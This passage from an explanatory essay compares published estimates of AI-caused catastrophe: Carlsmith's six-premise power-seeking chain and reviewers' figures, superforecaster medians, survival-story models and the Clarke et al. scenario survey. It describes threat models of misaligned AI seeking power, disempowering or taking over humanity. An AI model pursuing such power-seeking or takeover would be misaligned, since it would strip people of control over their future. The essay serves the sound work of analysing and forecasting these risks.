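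Which route looks more dangerous depends on the time horizon. Critch placed 80% of the loss-of-control risk (28 percentage points) before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. He placed 80% of the dehumanization risk (40 points) in the 2030s, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. Most of the extinction risk he forecasts by 2040 therefore comes from loss of control, but dehumanization accounts for 50 of the 85 points over the whole forecast. He agreed with the commenter that loss of control is the likelier cause if everyone is dead by 2035.

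Critch gave the remaining 15% to human survival, so his figures include no separate share for extinction by other routes, such as a terrorist's pathogen. He may have thought them negligible, or some may belong in the 50%. He expects 1–10% of people to go along with the replacement of humanity by machines, and says the AI systems involved may be doing exactly what such people want. Another forecaster might classify part of that risk as misuse. Like Christiano's remaining 54%, the 15% isn't a probability of a good future.

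### Figures that depend on what people do

A total can also be divided by the state of the world in which the danger arises. A forecaster might give a 60% chance to governments and companies making a strong effort to prevent catastrophe, and put the risk at 10% if they do and 50% if they don't. These are invented numbers, but they show the calculation:

0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.26

The 26% could refer to takeover alone or to every route together. This division shows how much the risk depends on political will, but not whether AI systems, terrorists or wars would cause the catastrophe. Christiano's estimates with and without efforts to prevent takeover divide the risk in the same way.

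In an online debate about AI risk, one participant gave doom 70% and called estimates below 20% very unreasonable. Another expected doom if people made little effort to avoid it, but thought they would make a substantial effort and lower the risk to about 20–30%. The first had in mind superintelligent systems gaining power through persuasion, hacking and perhaps warfare. The second thought developers would probably align individual systems well enough that no single one would take over, and saw most of the risk in an economy of many AI systems that drifts away from human needs. The two therefore probably disagreed about takeover by a single system far more than their totals suggest.

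The first participant broke down the 30% chance that things go well, but not the remaining 70%. About a third of the 30% came from a technical solution, such as finding a way to make AI honest, and two thirds from people agreeing not to build the most dangerous systems for several years.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has made a similar distinction without giving numbers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. His estimate of the risk before any response would therefore be higher than his p(doom), and an interviewer who asked him for "the risk" could get either estimate.

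### Amodei's and Bengio's figures

One of the most widely repeated estimates comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as giving a 10–25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization as a whole. This could be an AI takeover, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a war, and civilization might recover from some of these.

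Journalists have used the number for narrower events. *Behind the Curtain* defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, and listed Amodei's 10–25% as an example. That definition excludes catastrophes that humanity survives and those that people cause with less capable AI.

Amodei gave a new figure in September 2025, when an interviewer at a public event asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the question as being about AI destroying humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the answer to include threats to social systems, badly misused AI and runaway AI. Both are journalists' interpretations, and Amodei names no route in the words they quote. He gave the other 75% to things going "really,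 really well", which leaves nothing for middling futures, so he was probably not dividing the possibilities very carefully.

Amodei first gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization, and later a 25% chance of things going really badly. These aren't necessarily the same event, so the two estimates are weak evidence that he became more worried.

A year later, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warned that people mean different things by "doom". It then listed Amodei's 10–25% beside about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, without specifying what each number referred to. Another Axios article from the same day presented Hinton's figure as the chance of human extinction. If Hinton meant extinction, he could think it much more likely than Amodei does, even though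 their ranges overlap.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, also gave a total without naming a route. Scher and colleagues quote him as saying in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". They cite his estimate and Amodei's to show wide agreement that misaligned AI poses a serious threat, but the quotations don't fully support that claim because neither mentions misalignment. If Bengio divided his 20% evenly between misaligned AI and misuse, for example, his estimate for misaligned AI would be only 10%. The distinction matters to Scher and colleagues, who think humanity could probably survive misuse and AI-driven wars but not AI systems capable of permanently disempowering it.

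### A survey with two outcomes and no routes

Groups also publish undivided totals. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median.

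This question has a clear date and specific outcomes but does not mention AI, so a respondent could include a nuclear war in which AI played no part. One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Since most of those present worked on AI risk, AI probably accounts for most of the 25%, but we can't tell how much from the survey.

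A bigger problem with "disempowerment" is that respondents' comments differed on what it covers and whether it would be bad. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as we know them were gone. Another counted only futures in which humanity loses control and few or none of its values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that keeps many of those values. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

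People might choose to hand the world over to AI systems that share many human values. The second respondent would leave this future out of the total, while the third might well include it as a case of disempowerment that isn't bad. If both gave it a 20% chance, their totals could differ by 20 percentage points even though they expected the same things to happen. The median of 25% therefore summarizes answers to several different questions.

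The organisers asked about routes only as priorities. Attendees rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to each area, from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 (73%) wanted more resources for it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, mostly because people who expected AGI after 2032 wanted fewer resources for it.

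The attendees' answers don't show that they thought a human takeover more likely than an AI takeover, because the value of extra resources also depends on how much people already spend on a problem and whether more spending would help. Someone could give AI takeover 20% and human takeover 5%, and still want the next researcher to work on human takeover because hundreds already work on AI takeover. Three respondents gave reasons other than how likely a scenario is. One said they had focused on which areas were most neglected, another wanted less spent on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and a third favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians might understand it more easily.

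A critic of the survey added that the question was confusing. Some attendees may have wanted every area to grow, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and had to give something a negative score. The −0.14 for misaligned AI could reflect the assumption of a fixed budget.

The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people who shared a set of views, which the critic guessed made up about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Widely read memos at the summit had also recommended more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put some of them on the reading list. The critic argued that asking attendees about their priorities after that mostly amplifies existing voices.

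One organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects people who are worried about it, and that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover. But the organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda. The organiser thought the effect was real but smaller than the critic suggested. Another commenter replied that concern about existential risk was not the main issue, because several other groups, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development, share it but have quite different views. An attendee thought about half of the groups that commenter listed were decently represented.

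The reply partly answers the charge that the memos influenced the 73%, although the organiser was estimating when each person answered and didn't have the full data. It does less to defend the 25% as a view of experts in general. The organisers' report says the sample probably leans towards people who consider these risks serious, and publishing only the answers of those who consented may have skewed it further.

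## Estimates built as a chain of steps

Some forecasters estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route to it. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It divides AI takeover into six premises.

The premises concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands what it could do with power over people. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and the events they describe must all happen by 2070.

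| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
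| Disempowerment: the problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The last column also contains estimates of less extreme events. For example, Carlsmith's figures imply a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, whether or not people then regain control.

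In about a third of the possible futures, the chain ends at the first premise because nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If someone can, the same figures give a risk of about 8% (5.1% / 65%). A reader who now thinks such systems are almost certain to arrive by 2070 should start from 8% and then consider whether an earlier arrival changes the other five probabilities.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His note about the change gives no new figures for the premises. Shorter timelines can't be the whole explanation, because even a 100% probability for the first premise would raise the product to only 8%.

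He asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. His lowest and highest plausible values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Where other people's numbers diverge

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their comments. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of just under 3%. Because most of them judged the same six premises as Carlsmith, readers can see where the reviewers disagree with him.

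The table compares him with three of them: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*; the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo; and the philosopher David Thorstad. The last column gives median answers from a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasting company Good Judgment collected their answers in May 2023.

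| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
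| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Aschenbrenner gives the same figures as Carlsmith for three of the six premises, but his total is a tenth as large because his other three figures are moderately lower. They are lower by a factor of 2.6 for timelines, 2 for disempowerment and 1.9 for catastrophe, which multiply to about 10.

In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) disagrees with Carlsmith mainly about correction (whether people could contain a misaligned system) and catastrophe. He expects a world with many advanced AI systems, in which rivals would keep a misaligned one in check, much as competition restrains powerful states and companies. Carlsmith replied that misaligned systems could compete with each other and still leave humans powerless, just as competition among humans gives chimpanzees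 no say in what happens.

Thorstad's total is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because he assigns 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise, and their answers differ by the largest ratio on disempowerment.

The superforecasters differ from Carlsmith mainly on disempowerment. They are more pessimistic about the first three premises, which have a combined probability of 42% on their figures and 21% on his. Including the fourth premise brings the products fairly close, at 10.4% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters then give only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure grows into the disempowerment of humanity, while Carlsmith gives 40%. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about whether people could recover from a disaster than about whether AI will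 be powerful or hard to align.

The gap widens further at the final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on this premise because it is largely a question of ethics. He says their numbers have changed his mind somewhat, but not heavily, partly because their written arguments didn't move him much.

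### When the steps don't multiply to the total

The superforecasters' stated total of 1% is about five times the product of their answers. This is possible because each figure is a median, and a product of medians can be a poor guide to what anyone in the group believes. In an earlier round, when 21 superforecasters worked alone, the product was higher than the stated total. The medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, while the median total was 0.3%.

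Some individual answers are also inconsistent. Two superforecasters in the earlier round gave totals of 5% and 15%, but their answers for the premises multiply to about 0.007% and 0.4%. Each gave the same figure for disempowerment as for the total. They may have estimated how likely disempowerment was overall, instead of how likely it was once the first four premises had come true. Multiplying such an answer by the probabilities of those premises would count them twice and make the product far too small.

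Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The median answer was 6%. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so the two figures imply a risk of about 2.4%, more than twice their overall estimate for the six premises. The two estimates could both be right, because the 2.4% covers an extra 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't follow Carlsmith's steps.

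### Why the product is a floor

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. AI systems might still take over if a premise is false. For instance, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that doesn't meet the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for takeovers that don't strictly fit his premises.

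Carlsmith's figure also excludes cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and cases in which misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without seeking power. A terrorist's pathogen, a war between states or a gradual loss of human influence could all happen without any AI system trying to gain power against people's wishes. These routes would add to the total risk, but the product of Carlsmith's six numbers does not include them. If those numbers are right, 5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070.

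Another reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30%, which matches the product of his probabilities for the steps, and the risk of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI at 35–40%. The chain covers roughly three quarters or more of his total. Lifland is unusual in giving an overall figure. Thorstad's 0.00002%, for example, covers only Carlsmith's scenario, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about how likely he considers an AI-enabled war.

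An anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, objected that Carlsmith's framing leaves out the correlation between misuse and misaligned AI. A forecaster can avoid counting the overlap twice by adding to the 5% only the probability of misuse catastrophes that fall outside the chain.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite question. They ask how humanity could survive, and identify four possibilities:

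- technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI exists but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Each failure has a probability that assumes the earlier ones have already happened:

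P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that everything else has failed)

One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who gives the four survival stories probabilities of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, each on the assumption that the previous ones failed. The chances of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%:

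0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

This person's p(doom) is 21.6%. A "cultural plateau fan", who gives the same four stories 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, gets about 48%. Cappelen and colleagues offer both sets of numbers as illustrations and don't endorse either. They conclude only that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. They point out that someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving humanity must still give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75% of working in the remaining cases to keep the total under 5%.

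Small differences in each step can again produce very different totals. A person who gives each story a 90% chance arrives at a p(doom) of 0.01%, while someone who gives each story 10% arrives at about 66%. If a person is unsure and puts each story somewhere between 5% and 25%, the total could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower end as 24%, which appears to be an arithmetical slip, since 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is 0.316.)

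Carlsmith's method and that of Cappelen and colleagues both multiply conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's total is too low if he has overlooked a way for AI to take over, whereas Cappelen and colleagues' total is too high if they have overlooked a way for humanity to survive. Cappelen and colleagues suggest readers could add an option for "other survival stories". With four stories at 50% each, their total is 6.25%, and adding a fifth at 50% would halve it.

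The totals also refer to different events. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, while Carlsmith looks ahead roughly 50. Cappelen and colleagues include misuse by terrorists as well as misaligned AI, and deliberately don't break the total down by means of destruction. They define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Under that definition, humanity would survive if AI systems ruled politically but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably call the same future an existential catastrophe.

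### Eleven claims and 2.76%

A popular version of the method uses a list of 11 claims that would undermine the case for doom, for example that AGI isn't coming soon or that misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity. Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, compiled the list. In 2025 a blogger gave probabilities to most of the claims, combined the results in a flowchart and reached a 30.63% probability of doom by 2040. Three adjustments then reduced this figure to 2.76%.

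Not all the blogger's answers are clearly conditional on the earlier ones. Some are, such as the 20% chance that people would identify and stop a misaligned AGI if one emerged. But the blogger gives a 30% chance that intelligence leads to moral goodness, and later a 40% chance that AGI will be aligned with human interests by default. If moral goodness would make AGI aligned, the first possibility is part of the second. Once the first has been ruled out, the chance of alignment by default should fall to about 14%:

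(0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14

The blogger doesn't say whether the 40% already takes this into account. If it doesn't, the flowchart counts some good futures twice, and 30.63% is too low by the blogger's own reasoning.

The three adjustments matter much more. They reflect the failure of past predictions of doom, the low estimates of superforecasters, and the apparent lack of alarm among AI developers and governments. The blogger treats each as a Bayes factor, a number that measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another:

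0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0276

But Bayes factors apply to odds, not to probabilities. A probability of 30.63% is odds of about 0.44 (30.63 / 69.37). Multiplying those odds by the three factors gives about 0.04, or a probability of 3.8%. Each factor should also be conditional on the evidence already counted. Superforecasters presumably know about past predictions of doom, so treating their opinion and the historical record as separate evidence may count the same information twice.

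As a commenter noted, these factors largely determine the result. The answers about AI give a risk of nearly a third, and the estimate falls below 3% only because the blogger gives so much weight to what other people seem to think.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Many people who worry about AI risk distrust chains of this kind. They call the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, a term that Carlsmith attributes to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The objection has three parts:

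- People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. In a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, governments have probably proved less competent than one would have hoped, and this makes the next failure more likely.
- People may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every additional step lowers the total.
- The conclusion can be true even if some of the steps are false.

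If six steps each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the probability of all six is about 74%. A cautious forecaster who assigns 80% to each step will get only about 26%, without making a large mistake at any single step.

Two of the reviewers who raised this worry also gave the highest totals. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Nate Soares, another AI researcher, described the report as "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" (Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*), but condensed it to three steps of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His number is higher partly because his chain is shorter, and partly because he expects governments and companies to respond badly even if alignment turns out not to be especially hard.

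Carlsmith accepts the third part of the objection, which is why he calls his estimate a lower bound. He answers the first two parts by saying that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that he doesn't think the solution is to stop dividing claims into smaller ones. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that a direct guess would be more accurate.

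He also tested a shorter version of his argument, which merges the six premises into three. He gave these probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product is again about 5%. When he reworded both versions to ask whether things will go well, he got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. These results are weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent. Asking different people to judge the long and short versions would be a better test. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly, but someone who has just worked through six premises may no longer have an independent direct estimate.

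The opposite framing, which estimates the chance of completing every step to safety, can make the risk look too large. Lifland argues in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it could avoid one particular catastrophe. Reaching such a state may require several successes. If it requires four, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of reaching safety is 41%. A forecaster who treats every other future as a catastrophe will then put the risk at 59%.

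The reluctance to use extreme probabilities now makes the estimate of risk too high. If the true chance of each success is 95%, the chance of safety should be 81%, which is higher than the forecaster's estimate. A long list of ways to fail has the same effect. Someone who lists ten independent dangers and is unwilling to put any of them below 3% will get a total of at least 26%. Dividing them into 20 independent dangers with the same minimum raises this to 46%. Describing a danger in detail may also make it seem more likely, which would raise the total further.

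## Surveys that ask which scenario caused the catastrophe

A survey can also omit the overall probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Respondents assume that such a catastrophe has happened, then estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the cause. Their answers are conditional shares, since each respondent in effect divides 100% among the scenarios.

People with very different totals can answer the same question, but readers can't tell from the shares alone how likely anyone considers a scenario.

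Few researchers have surveyed people about which scenario would cause an AI catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) noted a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. An earlier survey had asked a small group of specialists this question.

### Five scenarios and "other"

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent an online questionnaire to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field. They received 75 replies, a response rate of 56%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in June 2021, summarises the results. Respondents chose among five scenarios and a category for all others.

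| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value |
| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence |
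| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence |
| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans so much worse that it causes an existential catastrophe, which would not have happened without them |
| Misuse | People intentionally use AI in a way that causes an existential catastrophe, other than in such a war |
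| Other | Anything else |

The superintelligence scenario takes its name from a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom. The scenarios about influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Christiano. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the survey, illustrates the problem with easy-to-measure goals. An AI system tasked with lowering the crime rate might make it as hard as possible for people to report crimes.

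Clarke and colleagues group these three scenarios because misaligned AI systems end up controlling the future in each. But the easy-to-measure-goals scenario has no clear moment at which AI seizes power, so it is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a coup. Another survey might well have listed it separately from takeover.

Respondents also had to know which catastrophes counted as "due to AI". The questionnaire's definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AGI, had it been built, would have prevented. The organisers replied that they meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents may not have realised this. A respondent who did realise it would have had to put that war under "other", because the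 war scenario covers only catastrophes that would not have happened without developments in AI.

### Level averages and divided respondents

The five named scenarios came out almost level.

| | Median share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other | 20% | 25% |
| The three takeover scenarios together | 50% | 49% |

Respondents gave superintelligence no larger a share of the risk than the other scenarios, although researchers had written far more about it. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for it since their first year in the field. As Clarke and colleagues note, they may have come to think that some other catastrophe would probably happen first, without finding superintelligence less plausible. For example, someone who always gave catastrophe by superintelligence a 5% probability would lower its share from 50%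 to 25% if new worries about war and misuse raised their total estimate from 10% to 20%.

The blog post's author had expected war and misuse to rank above superintelligence for a similar reason. Even if the arguments about superintelligence are right, people could destroy the world with weaker AI before anyone builds a superintelligent one.

Respondents disagreed widely, even though the average shares were similar across scenarios. Almost every respondent (96%) gave at least one scenario a share of 10% or less, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also received a share of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The middle half of the answers for superintelligence ranged from 5% to 20%.

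Clarke and colleagues also found that the answers for each scenario were on average 9 to 18 percentage points from their mean, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. The respondents therefore disagreed substantially, but were well short of complete polarisation.

Their jobs explain a little of this. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried somewhat more about AI systems with the wrong goals. The post estimates from the graphs that the difference was roughly 10% versus 15%.

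Few respondents were very confident in their estimates. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0, for answers picked at random, to 6, for being as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die.

### Why medians do not add

The median shares add up to less than 100%, even though some scenario must have caused the catastrophe. Five of the medians are 10–12.5% and one is 20%, for a total of 70–82.5%. The medians for the three takeover scenarios add up to only 30–37.5%, but the median respondent gave those scenarios 50% together.

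Three invented respondents can produce the same pattern.

| | Superintelligence | Influence-seeking AI | Easy-to-measure goals | Takeover total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |

All three people give takeover 50%, but each favours a different version of it. The size of the one high answer in each column affects the mean but not the median, which would still be 10% if Ana had said 12% for superintelligence instead of 30%. In the actual survey, each scenario likewise had a minority who strongly favoured it and raised its mean well above its median.

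Finding the group's median share for takeover requires adding up each person's answers for the takeover scenarios before taking the median. Scaling up the scenarios' separate medians to total 100% would still understate that share, putting it between 40% and 48%, depending on where each median lies in its range.

Means do add up to 100% if the same people answer every question and each person's shares total 100%. The survey's means total at least 105%. A more detailed summary gives means of 16% for superintelligence, 16% for influence-seeking AI and 18% for easy-to-measure goals. The remaining means are at least 15% each for war and misuse, and 25% for "other".

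Missing answers are a likely reason. The organisers told respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a slightly different group. The same summary gives war and misuse 26% together, less than the 30% or more that their separate means imply. The 26% appears to be what is left of 100% after subtracting 49% for takeover and 25% for "other".

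### Did the list produce the answers?

Someone with no idea which of the six options is most likely might give each an equal 16.7%. The means for the named scenarios are 15–18%, close enough to that figure that some respondents may have done this.

Psychologists have found that people tend to spread probability equally across the options they are given, even when they have relevant knowledge. Their answers therefore depend on how the questioner divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) illustrates it with the S&P 500 stock index. Some people estimate the chances that the index will end the year above or below 7,000. Others get a list that splits the range below 7,000 in two at 6,500. Past experiments suggest that the second group will give "above 7,000" a much lower probability, although the event is the same.

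Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people start from equal probabilities for all the listed events and then adjust them too little. In their five studies, this bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis, a field that uses such estimates.

A recent replication suggests that the effect is real but not very large or reliable. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several 2003 experiments on a sample of 603 Americans. They asked some participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, and the average answer was 32%. They asked the others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests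 seven, and the average was 27%.

The gap was wider in a question about a job applicant, even though participants had some evidence from reading part of a recommendation letter. They gave the applicant an average chance of 60% when the wording suggested two outcomes, and 48% when it suggested ten candidates. A question about share prices showed no clear effect, and neither did a test in which people chose between two rewards.

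To see whether the list could explain the survey's results, suppose that each answer is a mixture of what the respondent believes and an equal share:

reported share = (1 − w) × believed share + w × 16.7%

Here w is the weight of the list, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (complete influence). Suppose also that the respondents really believed, on average, that superintelligence had a 30% share. Then w would have to be 0.9 to bring their average answer down to 18%. A person with a w of 0.9 would give every scenario at least 15%, even those they considered impossible, but 96% of the respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less.

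The list must have influenced most people much less than that. About half of the respondents (51%) gave 5% or less to at least two scenarios, which in this model requires a w of 0.3 or lower. If w were 0.3 for everyone, means of 15% and 18% would correspond to average beliefs of about 14% and 19%. The named scenarios would still be nearly equal, and "other" would rise from 25% to 29%.

The averages are therefore close together mostly because respondents' strong, differing opinions cancel out, as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's do. This is only a simple model, and the bias may vary from person to person. But if every respondent had divided 100% equally, the individual answers would have looked quite different.

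The choice of options may have mattered more for the takeover scenarios as a group. They take up three of the six places on the list, so an equal division gives them 50%, which is exactly what the median respondent said. A questionnaire with one option for takeover beside war, misuse and "other" would have an equal share of 25%. With a w of 0.3, someone who believed that takeover had a 50% share would then answer 42.5%:

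0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%

Organisers could measure this by randomly splitting a group in half and giving each half a different list. Without such a test, it is safer to read the 50% as "roughly half, when takeover has three of the six options".

### Scenarios that share catastrophes

The options on the list also overlap. Clarke and colleagues ruled out some double counting in their descriptions, for example by excluding war from misuse. But a catastrophe in which a person deliberately builds a superintelligent system with hostile goals fits both the superintelligence scenario and misuse, and they didn't say where to put it.

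The organisers said one of the survey's main limitations was that its scenarios were not mutually exclusive. They asked readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios people find plausible, and said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again.

In 2023 a reader tried to use the shares to set priorities. The reader matched each scenario with a field of work and calculated that research on cooperation was only about half as important as research on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and a field might not correspond to a single scenario. Better cooperation, for instance, could make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

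The reader answered that the overlap between the three takeover scenarios and the other two didn't seem very large, and that uncertain estimates are still usable when nobody has better ones. The first point is plausible but hard to check, because the questionnaire had no question about how respondents classified mixed cases. The second doesn't address Clarke's objection about cooperation. If one kind of work reduces two risks, its value depends on how much it reduces each, which can't be worked out from the shares.

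The "other" option, which had the highest median, partly overlaps with the named takeover scenarios. Some researchers left comments describing what they had in mind. Most of these scenarios had no public write-up, but at least a few were explicitly variations on the named takeover scenarios. Part of the 25% mean share for "other" therefore belongs with takeover, whose mean share would lie somewhere between 49% and 74%. The upper end would require every "other" scenario to be a form of takeover, which is unlikely.

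### Shares and totals from the same people

The survey's full results were not public, but the *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* post reports some of them. The median respondent put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The median estimate was about 5% for the next 50 years and about 25% if nobody made a directed effort to prevent catastrophe.

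The post's author concluded that even people who work on aligning AI mostly put the probability of unaligned AI causing human extinction at about 10%. But the 10% covers every route to catastrophe, and an outcome could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. If takeover accounts for about half of the total, the probability of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is closer to 5%, and the probability of extinction caused by misaligned AI is even lower.

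Even the 5% is only a rough guess, because multiplying a group's typical share by its typical total can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a group has only two members:

- A pessimist puts the total at 50% and gives takeover a share of 80%, so the probability of catastrophe by takeover is 40%.
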